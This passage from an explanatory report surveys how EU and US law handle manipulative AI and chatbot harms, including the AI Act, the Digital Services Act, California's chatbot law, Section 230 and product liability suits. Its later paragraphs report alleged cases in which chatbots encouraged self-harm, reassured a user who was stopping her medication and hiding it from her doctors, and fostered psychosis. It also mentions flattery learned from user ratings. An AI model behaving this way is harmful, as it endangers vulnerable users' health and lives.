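European law includes some rules of this kind. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It also bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The ban covers effects as well as aims, so a company can't escape it just by saying it meant no harm. It is less clear whether flattery that emerged by accident from training on thumbs-ups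 would count as a purposefully manipulative technique. Proving significant harm would also be difficult, for the reasons in the last section.

The EU's Digital Services Act deals with feeds more directly. It requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, including risks from their recommender systems. California's law on companion chatbots is narrower and focuses on telling people that they are talking to a machine, on conversations about suicide, and on children.

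| Law | Main duty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Do not sell or use harmfully manipulative AI systems | Before release and during use, since February 2025 |
| EU Digital Services Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Every year, and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on those risks |
| California's companion chatbot law | Disclose that the chatbot is AI if users could be misled, have a protocol for suicidal users, and remind known minors to take breaks | From the first conversation, since January 2026; injured users can sue afterwards |
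| US negligence and product liability law | Compensate people whom a careless or defective product has harmed | After harm |

The Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring the kind of early planning needed to address Collingridge's dilemma. But it gives platforms a lot of freedom in how they measure risks, and it doesn't require a randomised trial or a holdout. It was written with platforms and search engines in mind, and it is less clear how far it applies to stand-alone chatbots.

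In the United States, most of the pressure comes from lawsuits, and courts are still deciding basic questions, including whether Section 230, a law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, also protects a company's own algorithm. A federal appeals court held in 2024 that TikTok's recommendations could count as its own speech, so Section 230 did not cover them. Another appeals court decided the following year that the law did protect Facebook's ranking. The Section 230 defence is weaker for chatbots because they write their own text, and Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reports that courts have rejected it.

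Product liability law covers only products, so it also matters whether a chatbot is one. In October 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University. It argued that ChatGPT can't be considered a product and that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In an earlier Florida case, over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III, a judge had let product liability claims against the companion app Character.AI go ahead. The Straits Times' *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, US lawsuit alleges* reports that the company and Google, which the boy's mother had also sued, settled in January 2026. Because of the settlement, no court decided whether the chatbot had caused his death.

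Several newer cases concern the slow, private harms that pre-release tests tend to miss. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with severe epilepsy, sued OpenAI in October 2026. They allege that ChatGPT repeatedly reassured her as she cut down her medication and hid this from her doctors. She died that February. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said that it involved an older version of ChatGPT, and that newer versions are better at recognising when someone needs urgent attention. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes three other suits, one over the suicide of a 15-year-old boy and two by people who say that months of conversation with ChatGPT led to psychosis. Kentucky's attorney general is suing Character.AI, alleging that its design puts engagement before children's well-being. The courts have not yet tested any of these allegations.

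Lawsuits can uncover internal documents and chat records that researchers never see, and the prospect of damages gives companies a financial reason to avoid harming users. But they come years after the harm, and they are best suited to cases where someone has died and a transcript exists. Someone who has become a little lonelier or more hostile has no realistic claim, even if millions of others have changed in the same way. A lawsuit also needs a defendant who can pay. Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI, which faced several suits over the deaths of minors and was struggling to earn revenue, declared bankruptcy in October 2026.
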